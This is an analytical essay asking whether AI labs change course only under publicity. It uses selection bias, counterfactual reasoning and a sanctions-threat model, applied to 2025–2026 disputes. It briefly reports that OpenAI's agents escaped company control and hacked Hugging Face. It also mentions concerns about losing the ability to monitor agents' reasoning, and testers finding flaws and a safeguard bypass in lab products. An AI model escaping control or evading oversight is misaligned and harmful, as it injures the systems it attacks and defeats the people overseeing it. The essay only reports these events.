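# Does only publicity move AI labs? Selection bias and the problem of attributing cause

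## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Someone who thinks a lab is doing something dangerous can raise it with the lab privately or make it public. People who work on AI safety have long disagreed about which of these changes what labs do. The most sweeping answer is that labs ignore private warnings and act only once a matter becomes public. This claim matters because it affects where employees, advisers and campaigners put their effort, but it is hard to test because outsiders mostly learn of the disputes that became public.

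Both kinds of pressure occurred in one week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and wrote on the social network X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, were "gambling with our lives". This is publicity, meaning the exposure of a concern to people outside the lab and its confidants, whether through the press, an open letter, a campaign or a public resignation. Some employees of AI companies then urged their top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). This is private pressure, meaning a request, warning or threat that reaches a lab without public exposure. Staff can apply it, and so can advisers, investors, lawyers, testers and officials. The two were not independent here, since Coxon's posts emboldened many of his colleagues to speak up.

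### Four versions of the claim

"Only publicity works" is easy to confuse with weaker statements that need different evidence. The table separates four of them. A quiet success is a change that private pressure produced but nobody publicly credited to it.

| Version | What it asserts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Labs never act on a concern unless it becomes public | A complete record of private requests in which every one failed | One confirmed quiet success |
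| Necessity | Most changes that labs make in response to concerns would not have happened without publicity | Proof, for most of those changes, that the lab would have held out had the matter stayed private | A count in which most changes needed no publicity |
| Rate | A public attempt succeeds more often than a private one | A higher success rate for public attempts, from full lists of both kinds on matters of similar difficulty | An equal or higher success rate for private attempts |
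| Speed | Publicity brings a change sooner than private pressure does | Shorter times from first warning to change | Equal or longer times |

One confirmed case of a lab yielding to a private memo refutes the strict version, that only publicity moves labs, but barely weakens the other three. Someone who thinks publicity is usually necessary can accept a handful of quiet successes, or a few dozen if the total number of changes is large.

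The rate version can also be true when the necessity version is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff and advisers make 200 private requests in a year and 20 succeed, while campaigners run 10 public campaigns and 4 succeed. Publicity then works 40% of the time and private pressure 10%, so the rate version is true. But 20 of the 24 changes happened without publicity, so the necessity version is false. An outsider who knew only of the four public successes would probably believe both versions.

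The speed version of the claim depends heavily on when we start counting. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers in autumn 2026. Korbak says he had spent months warning inside the company that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are thinking, and that he believes this was why he lost his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the dismissals had to do with safety concerns. On 8 October the three made their case in a public letter. If OpenAI were to change its monitoring practice a week later, the response time would be one week counted from the letter, but many months counted from Korbak's first internal warning. Counting from the letter would also credit it with any persuading that the earlier warnings had done.

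All four versions need a definition of success, and a loose one makes publicity look more effective. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a forum essay, warns that campaigns against companies can easily reward them for looking better rather than being better. Public pressure naturally draws public promises, so publicity will appear to work well if a promise counts as a change. If only altered conduct counts, some of those successes will drop out, and a few unannounced repairs might be added.

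### Publicity as a cause

Saying that publicity caused a change means comparing two outcomes for the same lab, concern and date. Y₁ is what the lab does if the concern becomes public, and Y₀ is what it does if the concern does not. Publicity had an effect to the extent that Y₁ and Y₀ differ. If the lab would have made the same change later, publicity sped it up. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so an observer who sees Y₁ has to infer Y₀, the counterfactual, from other evidence.

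The same week in September shows how much depends on that inference. Coxon posted on Tuesday. On Saturday Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace and said that his company would voluntarily let third-party evaluators work inside it to report incidents and track safety practices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon said that OpenAI would follow. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) places these pledges in the context of both the attention Coxon had drawn and an event in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, a software company. Coxon himself wrote that warning shots of that kind had made agreements between American labs more viable. Without his posts, the July attack would still have happened, along with any effect it had already had on opinion inside the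 labs.

In a related case, it is easier to say what would have happened without the publicity. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. News of the talks broke during the uproar, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that they had begun earlier, prompted by a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. If so, that week's publicity cannot have started the talks, though it may have sped them up or made them harder to abandon. The essay was public too, but it was a lab chief's own proposal rather than a concern exposed by outsiders.

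The difference between Y₁ and Y₀ sometimes leaves no visible trace. The three researchers urged OpenAI in their letter to keep its promise on outside evaluators, and the company replied that it was still committed to them and agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If OpenAI keeps the promise, the letter may have stopped a retreat, or OpenAI may never have meant to retreat. In both cases OpenAI would have done what it said it would, so a list of "changes after publicity" would leave the case out.

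"Without publicity" also needs defining, because if Coxon had not posted, he might have left silently or stayed and pressed the same points on his managers. The strict and necessity versions of the claim concern whether the change would have happened if the matter had stayed private, regardless of what anyone did in private. The rate and speed versions compare publicity with private pressure as alternative uses of the same effort. For those versions, evidence that Coxon's posts achieved more than silence would have is not enough to show that they achieved more than a year of arguing inside Anthropic would have.

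### Necessary and sufficient causes

Publicity was necessary for a change if the change would not have happened without it. It was sufficient if, in the circumstances, it would have caused the change whatever else people did. Under the strict version, publicity is necessary for every change but need not be sufficient for any. A long list of failed campaigns is therefore no evidence against the strict version, though it would be evidence against the rate version.

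A dispute over a draft law in the autumn of 2026 shows that publicity is not always sufficient. Anthropic had been privately circulating a federal AI bill, and the text leaked. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that the draft gave the power to halt a dangerous training run to one federal official and one court, and that it barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Heavy criticism followed online. In the newsletter issue *AI #191*, thezvi thought that Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and that Amodei's later response was better, though the situation remained troubling. Anthropic then said it would rewrite the language on state law. According to Wiblin, the company offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not stop training or deployment,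 which was the point he cared about most. The outcry seems to have led Anthropic to concede only the lesser points.

It is hard to tell whether publicity was necessary for even that concession. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted the bill in a way that made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. People who do not know about a draft cannot argue against it, even in private. The leak both informed the critics and put pressure on the company, so we cannot tell from this case whether the same critics could have won the same rewrite by letter if Anthropic had shown them the text in confidence.

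Publicity can also be necessary without being enough on its own. *15 levers to influence frontier ai companies* argues that outside pressure gives safety-minded employees leverage within the company. A newspaper story may then fail at a lab where no employee takes it up, and an employee's appeal may fail until the story appears. If the lab changes after both, the journalist and the employee could each truthfully say that it wouldn't have changed without them.

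### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

Nobody observes what a lab would have done without publicity, so a case for or against publicity rests on indirect evidence, which varies in strength. The measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. Multiplying the odds one held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

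Take the draft bill again. One explanation is that the criticism caused the promised rewrite, and the rival is that Anthropic would have revised the language anyway as the bill went round Congress. The clue is that the rewrite concerns a part of the text that critics had attacked. Say that this match has a probability of 0.9 if the criticism was the cause and 0.3 if it was not (both figures are for illustration), and that a reader began with odds of 1 to 2 that the criticism was the cause:

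1/2 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/2

The clue raises the reader's probability from 33% to 60%. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 10 would reach only 3 to 10, or 23%, on the same clue. The two can agree about how strong the clue is and still disagree about the case.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, however vivid it is. A list of public victories therefore does little to support the strict version of the claim, because such victories are about as likely if private pressure often works as if it never works. The list does count against the view that publicity achieves nothing. The absence of known private victories would be better evidence for the strict version if we could assume that private victories usually come to light.

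### Who argues what

Wiblin openly advocates outside pressure, but he doesn't claim that only publicity works. In a piece that 80,000 Hours (2026) published on 3 November, which presents making trouble for AI companies as a proper occupation, he calls the track record of holding them to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. This is closest to the rate version of the claim, because it concerns results relative to effort, but a comparison with private pressure would require an estimate of the effort people put in privately. He counts employees who object loudly inside a company alongside journalists and campaigners, and he asks Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure over the bill because he thinks the policy team would probably see reason. Under the strict version, that pressure would work only if the staff went public. When he argues that this kind of pressure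 is fast, he is comparing it with legislation, which he thinks will often come too late.

Other advocates reason from campaigns for animal welfare, in which activists won promises from food companies by threatening their reputations. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* treats that record as a success worth learning from. These campaigners often start with friendly meetings and turn to protest if the company refuses, so they win some promises in private, under an implicit threat of publicity. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays a modest premium on one ingredient, but a lab that slows down while its rivals do not may expect to lose far more. That should make the lab harder to move, although competition also makes any disruption from a campaign more damaging to it.

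Some writers prefer publicity because of their experience with private discussion. The forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* was published without advance notice to the parties concerned because its writer had found private discussion of such things "more paralyzing than helpful". That remark is about consulting other people before criticising a lab, so it is only indirect evidence about petitioning the lab itself. The writer also doubts that OpenAI's structure and culture leave an insider much room to improve things, which comes close to the necessity version for one company, but still wants to keep some diplomatic relations with OpenAI. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, is harsher. Interviewed by Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.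 That is a judgement on the people who join, and it leaves open how often private warnings succeed. The episode also covers the common worry that her approach may alienate allies for little benefit.

Defenders of private conversation hold that one-to-one meetings persuade better. A meeting can reach the person who makes the decision and address that person's reasons, whereas outside critics often know too little about a lab's plans and incentives to propose anything it could use. Defenders also argue that public attacks reduce access, since staff who feel that friends are plotting against them may cut off contact. Managers may learn to treat every criticism as a public-relations problem. Staff who already had doubts leave, and those who stay are more committed and less willing to listen. These arguments rest on how people tend to behave, without a count of cases to support them.

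Wiblin and his opponents make opposite predictions about how employees respond to public criticism of their company. Wiblin thinks publicity works largely through employees, because companies fear that staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys and that hiring will suffer. His opponents expect criticism to make employees unite in the company's defence. After Coxon's posts, the Anthropic employees whose messages The Irish Times quoted were pleased that he had made the group chat public, and staff at several labs began to organise, which fits Wiblin's prediction. But the newspaper relied on a dozen employees who were willing to talk to a reporter, and defensive employees were unlikely to be among them.

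The answer may also differ between labs and change over time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the dismissed researchers wrote that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly inside OpenAI until the week they lost their jobs, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The letter does not establish that private pressure used to work there, because OpenAI could have allowed objections without acting on them. But if the researchers are right about the fear, fewer people at OpenAI will now try private pressure, and the necessity version could become truer of the company without publicity becoming more effective.

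*The current bottleneck is political will* argues that safety practices will have to be enforced, because competition has kept companies from adopting even basic ones, many of which were proposed from the start. Someone who holds this view could accept that publicity beats private pressure on every measure in the table and still expect both to fail wherever a safeguard would make a lab fall behind its competitors.

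## Why are private successes missing from the record?

When a lab changes course after a private warning, outsiders often never learn about the warning. Both the lab and the person who gave the warning may have reasons not to mention it. If the lab ignores the warning, though, that person may go to a reporter. Outsiders are therefore more likely to hear about private warnings that failed than ones that worked. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the cases people can see differ systematically from the rest.

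### Who could report a quiet success

A lab that drops a plan after an employee objects can present the new plan as its own judgement. To credit the employee, it would have to admit that it had been about to do something worse. Even a lab that describes outside advice openly may leave out who gave it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its tests of whether attackers could retrain the model for dangerous uses. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists recommendations that OpenAI adopted and three that it rejected, with reasons, but doesn't say which reviewer made each one.

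Advisers and testers depend on the lab for their next invitation. An adviser who boasts about changing an executive's mind embarrasses the executive and may not be shown the next draft. Testers are often bound by a contract too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract terms make both the tester's work and the terms of the agreement confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, so some private successes could still become public later.

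METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the gpt-oss reviewers. Its account of the review (METR, 2025) originally described differences between OpenAI's published research paper and an earlier draft, to show how the company had followed up one recommendation. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential, and METR complied. Outsiders would need such a comparison to see whether the advice had changed anything. METR judged that OpenAI had only partly met the recommendation, so the removed evidence concerned a disappointing response rather than a success.

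A lab can also affect what outsiders learn without removing any criticism. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the team was checking for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. If an approved report mentions no private dispute, readers can't infer that there was none.

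Current and former lab employees described similar limits in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and added that some of them feared retaliation. Under such an agreement, employees can argue for a change inside the lab but cannot publicly describe the outcome, whether they win or lose.

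An employee who fails to persuade managers to fix a problem has more reason to risk speaking publicly. One whose managers fixed it gains little by calling a journalist, and the journalist would get only a story about a company that listened to its staff. If OpenAI had acted on Tomek Korbak's internal warnings, he and his two colleagues would probably not have written their public letter, and outsiders might never have heard about the warnings.

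### Two worlds with the same public record

Many cases that people cite for the power of publicity are escalated cases, in which someone raised a concern in private, the lab refused or ignored it, and the matter then became public. Suppose a critic lists only the escalated cases that ended in a change. Private pressure will fail and publicity will succeed in every case on the list, whatever their true success rates, because a case had to meet both conditions to be included. Adding the escalated cases that ended without a change would help, but we would learn only how often publicity works once private pressure has failed.

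An invented example shows how much these missing successes can matter. In one scenario, people make 100 private approaches to labs. Forty succeed quietly and 60 fail. Twenty of the failures go public, and 12 of those bring a change. In a second scenario, people make 60 private approaches and all of them fail. The same 20 go public and bring the same 12 changes, so the public record is identical in both scenarios.

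| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Private approaches | 100 | 60 |
| Quiet successes | 40 | 0 |
| Private failures | 60 | 60 |
| Failures that become public | 20 | 20 |
| Changes after publicity | 12 | 12 |
| Private success rate | 40% | 0% |

An outsider sees only the 20 public disputes and the 12 changes, which are identical in both worlds. If H is the number of quiet successes and F the number of private failures, the private success rate is

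H/(H + F)

The public record contains a third of F and none of H. This record is equally probable whether the private success rate is 0% or 40% (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives no reason to favour either rate.

The necessity version of the claim, that most changes would not have happened without publicity, is nevertheless true in World B and false in World A. If publicity caused the 12 changes, it caused every change in World B. In World A there were 52 changes, and 40 of them (77%) needed no publicity. The rate version is harder to judge, even with the whole table. In World A, publicity worked in 60% of the disputes that reached the public, and private pressure worked in 40% of all approaches. But disputes that become public may be harder than those that end quietly, so comparing the two percentages is not fair.

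Someone who believes that private pressure never works could object that 40 successes would not all stay secret, because labs like to look responsive and former staff talk. The objection is fair, but its strength depends on how likely a private success is to become known. If each success has a 5% chance of becoming known, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 stay hidden is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In World B there are no private successes, so the chance of hearing about none is 100%. Silence would therefore favour World B by a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. If each success had only a 1% chance of becoming known, the ratio would be about 1.5, which is close to no evidence. Confidentiality rules weaken the argument from silence further, because one contract can hide many successes at once, so their chances of becoming known are not independent.

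### The failures that nobody hears about

Private failures are missing from the record too, since 40 of the 60 in each world never become public. Someone who learned of all 40 quiet successes in World A, but only of the 20 failures that went public, would calculate a private success rate of 40/60, or 67%. That is as far from the true rate of 40% as an estimate of 13% would be.

Which way an estimate errs depends on which outcome is easier to see. Let v be the share of quiet successes that become known and w the share of private failures that become known. Then

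known successes / known failures = (H/F) × (v/w)

The known cases give the right success rate only if v and w are equal. Suppose one of World A's 40 quiet successes becomes public, along with 20 of its 60 failures. An outsider would see one success in 21 cases and put the rate at about 5% instead of 40%. Press coverage probably understates the rate in this way. Labs' own announcements probably overstate it, since a lab can choose to describe the requests it granted.

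The record of public attempts is also incomplete, because people remember the campaign that preceded a change and forget the open letter that no newspaper covered. If the example had included 30 more public attempts that drew no attention and changed nothing, publicity would have worked in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24%, rather than 60%. Leaving out unnoticed attempts is reasonable if the question is what attention does to a lab. But an employee deciding whether to go public doesn't know whether anyone will pay attention, so for that decision the unnoticed attempts count as failures.

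### When the visible change is cosmetic

The 12 changes after publicity may also matter less than they seem to if some of them only make the lab look better. Tyler Johnston, who has campaigned for cage-free eggs, illustrates this risk in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* with a campaign against responsible scaling policies. In these policies, labs set out what safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. The campaigners considered the policies inadequate and ran advertisements quoting lab leaders who had admitted that AI could end in catastrophe.

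Johnston thinks it is good for lab leaders to talk openly about the danger, because this encourages legislators and the public to take the danger seriously. If campaigners use such statements against the labs, he expects leaders to make fewer of them. He also expects labs to hesitate to publish a useful but incomplete safety policy if doing so brings more criticism than having no policy. In both cases the lab would face less criticism without reducing any risk. A policy that a lab decides not to publish leaves no public record, so a tally of what campaigns achieved would miss this harm.

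One commenter disagreed, saying lab heads were unlikely to go quiet because others would then take over the public debate. Another thought the advertisements were justified anyway, since the public would reasonably ask why people who believe this are building the technology. The commenters argued about how the leaders would behave without offering data on their past behavior.

Campaign groups' statements are also a biased measure of success. Mercy for Animals publicly commended the fast-food chain Popeyes for making a commitment on chicken welfare. Johnston interprets the praise as a way to show Popeyes and its competitors that progress is rewarded, and he doubts the writer believed the company had solved its problem. A researcher who took such statements at face value would overestimate what the pressure achieved. In the example above, if 5 of the 12 changes turned out to be cosmetic, the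 success rate of publicity would fall from 60% to 35%.

### Soares's comments on an OpenAI draft

The two worlds show only that H could be large. To find out whether it is, we need cases where someone recorded both what they asked a lab for in private and what the lab then did. Such a record exists for OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which states the company's strategy for building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. Before publishing it in early 2023, Sam Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group far more pessimistic about AI than OpenAI. Soares later set the draft, his comments and the final text side by side in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

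His comparison covers 23 passages. OpenAI edited 14 of them and left 8 unchanged. For the remaining one, Soares withheld the draft wording and wrote only that it was similar to the published version. Fourteen edits in 23 passages looks like a lot of influence, but several of the comments asked for nothing. Some were only "+1" or "hooray". Sorting the 22 clear cases by the kind of comment gives a baseline:

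| Soares's comment | Edited | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism, question or suggestion | 10 | 4 |
| Praise only | 4 | 4 |

OpenAI edited 10 of the 14 passages that Soares questioned (71%) and 4 of the 8 that he simply praised (50%), so Altman was evidently revising the whole text. If the 14 edits had been spread at random over the 22 passages, ten or more would have fallen on questioned passages about 29% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the comments mattered.

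The content of the edits is better evidence. In the draft, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing its models came to outweigh the benefits. Soares found this too vague, and in the final text OpenAI specified "plans around continuous deployment". OpenAI had also written that safety and capability often have to advance together. Soares replied that everyone would die if labs kept to anything like the current ratio between the two, and OpenAI added a sentence on the importance of raising "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress". He also wrote that an approach mentioned in one sentence would basically not work unless the early systems were already well aligned, and OpenAI deleted the sentence.

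These matches make it more likely that Soares influenced the text, but they do not prove it. In the acknowledgments to his post, reproduced in full on the Alignment Forum, Altman thanks ten named people and the OpenAI team for reviewing drafts. Among them are Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner, who had all thought about AI risk for years and could have asked for the same edits. Altman doesn't say who asked for what, and he could also have thought of the changes himself. The other reviewers' comments would help settle this, especially if they came before Soares's and the edits were dated.

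Private pressure can also produce cosmetic changes, and some of these edits changed less than the comparison suggests. The deleted sentence referred back to OpenAI's approach to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but the final text still includes a plan to use AI to help with alignment. OpenAI moved the remark that progress "could hit a wall" to another passage rather than deleting it. It left four of the questioned passages unchanged. Three of those concern a gradual transition or a slower takeoff, and Soares had objected each time that releasing models continuously would do little to bring these about. He concluded that Altman had cut and reworded sentences to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements.

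This case is public partly because Soares was dissatisfied. He had hoped to start a discussion with Altman, believed he had failed, and published his comments with blunter versions added. He withheld parts of the draft at Altman's request. If Altman had replied at length and rewritten the strategy, Soares would have had less reason to publish.

### Flaws fixed after government testing

Cause is easier to establish when the private message contains information that the lab lacked. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control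 of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. After more work, it found a method that succeeded about half the time. It reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The public learned of this from OpenAI's account on 12 September.

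This repair is hard to explain without the private report, because OpenAI couldn't have scheduled a fix for flaws it didn't know about. OpenAI might have found the flaws itself later, in which case CAISI brought the repair forward. The details come from OpenAI, but government accounts broadly agree. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has described the companies' security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, confirms the joint work and refers readers to the companies for specifics.

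The repair shows that labs sometimes act on a private warning, which refutes the strict version as it is usually stated. Its defenders could reply that no pressure was involved, because OpenAI had invited the testers, wanted to know about security flaws and lost little by fixing them. They could then claim only that labs ignore private warnings when acting on them would mean giving up something the lab wants to keep, such as a launch date. A one-day security fix is not evidence against this narrower claim.

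Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a second case, in which government testers found an attack that got past the system Anthropic uses to block harmful requests. Anthropic decided that patching the single weakness was not enough, so it restructured the safeguards. That probably took more effort than OpenAI's repair, but it still served a goal the company already had.

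Both companies chose what to disclose and used these cases to argue for voluntary cooperation with governments. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the British institute, some of which led to product fixes, some to changes in how it enforces its policies and some to further training of its filters. It doesn't say how many led to nothing, so F is unknown even for this one collaboration.

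## Are the disputes that become public the hardest ones?

A lab that gets a private warning can often guess that the matter will become public if it refuses to act. If it expects to give way under publicity, it may as well do so early and avoid the embarrassment. The disputes that become public would then mostly be those in which the lab cares too much about its plan to give it up. This is strategic selection, a selection bias that arises because the parties' own choices decide which disputes become public. It would distort the public record even if nobody had signed a confidentiality agreement.

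Scholars of economic sanctions have studied the same problem for decades. A government that wants another to change a policy may threaten to restrict trade or aid, and impose the restriction if the threat fails. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the standard list of sanctions and counted 34% of those used between 1900 and 1990 as successes. Robert Pape reassessed their cases and put the figure at about 5%. Governments nevertheless kept imposing sanctions. One explanation is that these figures understate how well sanctions work, because the governments that would give in to them do so when threatened.

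### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this explanation by looking for threats that ended without sanctions. The standard list had too few to be much help, only 5 of its 116 cases. Both governments often prefer to keep such episodes secret, because the target doesn't want to be seen giving in and the government making the threat may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner therefore used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where officials follow a formal procedure that leaves a record of each threat. He counted a threat as successful only if the target carried out what it had promised.

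Across his 195 episodes, the United States won significant concessions in 90 of the 135 where it imposed no sanctions (67%) and in 25 of the 60 where it did (42%). The success rate was also higher without sanctions in environmental disputes (92% against 53%) and trade disputes (56% against 33%), though the trade result narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. In labour disputes, 15 of the 26 episodes without sanctions succeeded, compared with none of the 7 with sanctions.

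The 67% leaves out any threats that failed and led to sanctions, so it is not the success rate of all threats. If each of the 60 sanctions followed such a threat, threats worked in 90 of 195 cases, or 46%, which is barely better than the 42% for sanctions. The bias in the record is still large, because 90 of the 115 successes came without sanctions, and a list of imposed sanctions would omit that 78%.

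Drezner also compared two lists of Russian sanctions from the same period. One contained five cases in which Russia had imposed sanctions, with a success rate of 40%. His own list, which included threats, had 39 cases and a success rate of 59%.

Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, looked for the bias without using data on threats. He modeled American sanctions since 1945 with two linked equations, one for whether the United States had sanctions on a country in a given year and one for whether the sanctions succeeded. He estimated a correlation of −0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1, between what the two equations left unexplained. Unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely therefore also made them less likely to succeed, as one would expect if easy targets gave in before the United States imposed sanctions.

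The same correlation could have other explanations, such as the United States punishing hostile governments without expecting them to change. Drezner objects that Nooruddin's model has no threat stage, and that his measure of success depends on how long sanctions last. Nooruddin counts a success only in the final year of a sanction, so every year the embargo on Cuba continues counts as another failure.

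### A model of threats and bluffs

In 1999, Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers proposed a model of how easy targets drop out. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes the model and tests some of its predictions. The model begins after one government, the sender, has threatened another, the target, with sanctions. Yielding targets would give way once sanctions began, while stubborn targets would rather endure them. The sender knows the share of yielding targets, p, but can't tell which type it faces.

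The target either gives way to the threat or holds out. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target chooses again. The sender gains σ if the target changes its policy. Full sanctions cost the sender c, but only a fraction δ of that if the target gives way after the sender imposes them.

| Outcome | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|
| Target gives way to the threat | σ |
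| Target holds out and sender backs down | 0 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target gives way | σ − δc |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target stands firm | −c |

A stubborn target always holds out. A yielding target may hold out too, hoping the sender will mistake it for a stubborn one and back down. If yielding targets never bluffed, holding out would prove that a target was stubborn, so the sender would always back down and bluffing would be safe. If they always bluffed, and there were enough of them, the sender would always impose sanctions and bluffing would be a mistake. In the model's equilibrium, therefore, yielding targets bluff some of the time and the sender imposes sanctions some of the time.

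Let h be the probability that a yielding target holds out. At the settling point, the sender must expect the same payoff from imposing sanctions as from backing down, because otherwise it would always choose the better option. Out of all targets, a share ph are yielding ones that hold out, and a share 1 − p are stubborn. Sanctions gain the sender σ − δc against the yielding ones and lose it c against the stubborn ones, while backing down is worth 0. So

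ph(σ − δc) = (1 − p)c

and therefore

h = c(1 − p) / (p(σ − δc))

Suppose p = 0.6, σ = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.5. Then h = 0.4/2.1, or about 0.19. Out of 100 targets, 60 are yielding, and about 49 of those give way to the threat. The other 11 hold out along with the 40 stubborn ones. When the sender imposes sanctions on a target that has held out, the sanctions work in about 11 of 51 cases, or 22%.

The model also determines how often the sender carries out its threat, which depends on what the target has at stake. If the sender does so in a third of the cases where the target holds out, outsiders see 17 disputes, and the target gives way in about 4 of them. They don't see the 49 cases where the target gave way to the threat or the 34 where the sender backed down.

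### A lab in place of the target

The same reasoning can apply to a lab if we treat publicity as the sanction. The sender is then an employee, adviser or campaigner who asks for a change in private and may go public if the lab refuses. The cost c could be the loss of a job, friendships or access to executives. Whether a lab is yielding or stubborn depends on the demand as well as the lab. A lab might readily fix a security flaw but refuse to postpone a launch, no matter who asked or how publicly.

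Escalated cases would then over-represent stubborn labs and burdensome demands. In the example, stubborn labs make up 40% of all targets but 78% of those that hold out. Someone who studied only escalated cases would conclude that labs rarely listen, even though about half had given in to a private request backed by a threat.

The bias also makes publicity look weaker than it is. Publicity's 22% success rate comes from disputes that private pressure had already failed to settle. In this example, if the critics had gone public against all 100 labs without asking first, 60 would have given way, compared with 49 of the same 100 under a private threat. Comparing 49% with 22% therefore doesn't refute the rate version of the claim, that a public attempt succeeds more often than a private one.

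The 60% is still not a reason for an employee to skip the private request. An employee who asks privately first and goes public only after a refusal can win some disputes without the drawbacks of publicity, and can still go public in the rest. This does not hold if the lab would use the warning to silence the employee or prepare its defence, a case the model leaves out.

### Credit for the threat of publicity

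In the model, targets give way in private because they fear what would follow a refusal. If labs behave like this, some private successes are partly due to the threat of publicity, even though no publicity occurred. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) describes how this happens in campaigns against companies. It defines a campaign as a demand, a promised reward and a threatened harm. A company that is open to pressure gives in if its loss from conceding would be no greater than the reward and the harm combined.

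One of their cases concerns the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group that wanted American retailers to stop selling wood from old-growth forests. After winning over Home Depot, the group prepared advertisements aimed at customers of a rival chain, Lowe's. Lowe's agreed to the demands before any advertisements ran. A researcher looking for earlier publicity about Lowe's would find no advertisements from this campaign and might credit private persuasion for the change.

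A public fight with one company can also produce a quiet success at another. When the same group campaigned against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects, Citigroup resisted for three years before conceding. Bank of America, the group's next target, conceded immediately. It probably did so partly because of what had happened to Citigroup, so the public campaign deserves some credit for both concessions.

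Companies may even change before anyone approaches them. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) argues that the threat of campaigns may have a greater effect than the campaigns, because activists can threaten many more companies than they have the means to target. In Baron's model, a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns, since more companies improve their practices to avoid one. A quiet year for public criticism of labs could therefore mean that labs fear publicity more, though it could also mean that critics have given up.

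This matters for the necessity version of the claim, that most changes would not have happened without publicity. In the earlier example of World A, labs made 52 changes, 40 of them in private. Suppose that labs made 30 of those 40 private changes only because they feared exposure. Publicity itself would have caused at most 12 of the 52 changes (23%), so the necessity version is still false. But 42 of the 52 (81%) would have depended on the possibility of publicity. Someone who says that labs respond only to public pressure may be counting the threat of publicity as well as publicity itself.

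The two figures matter for different decisions. A government considering a law to protect whistleblowers should count the 30 changes, because labs would have less to fear if their staff could never speak out. For an employee choosing between a memo and a newspaper, the 30 changes would count in favour of the memo, since the memo was enough in each case. But memos would work less well if nobody ever went to a newspaper, just as the sender in the sanctions model has to impose sanctions occasionally or its threats will stop working.

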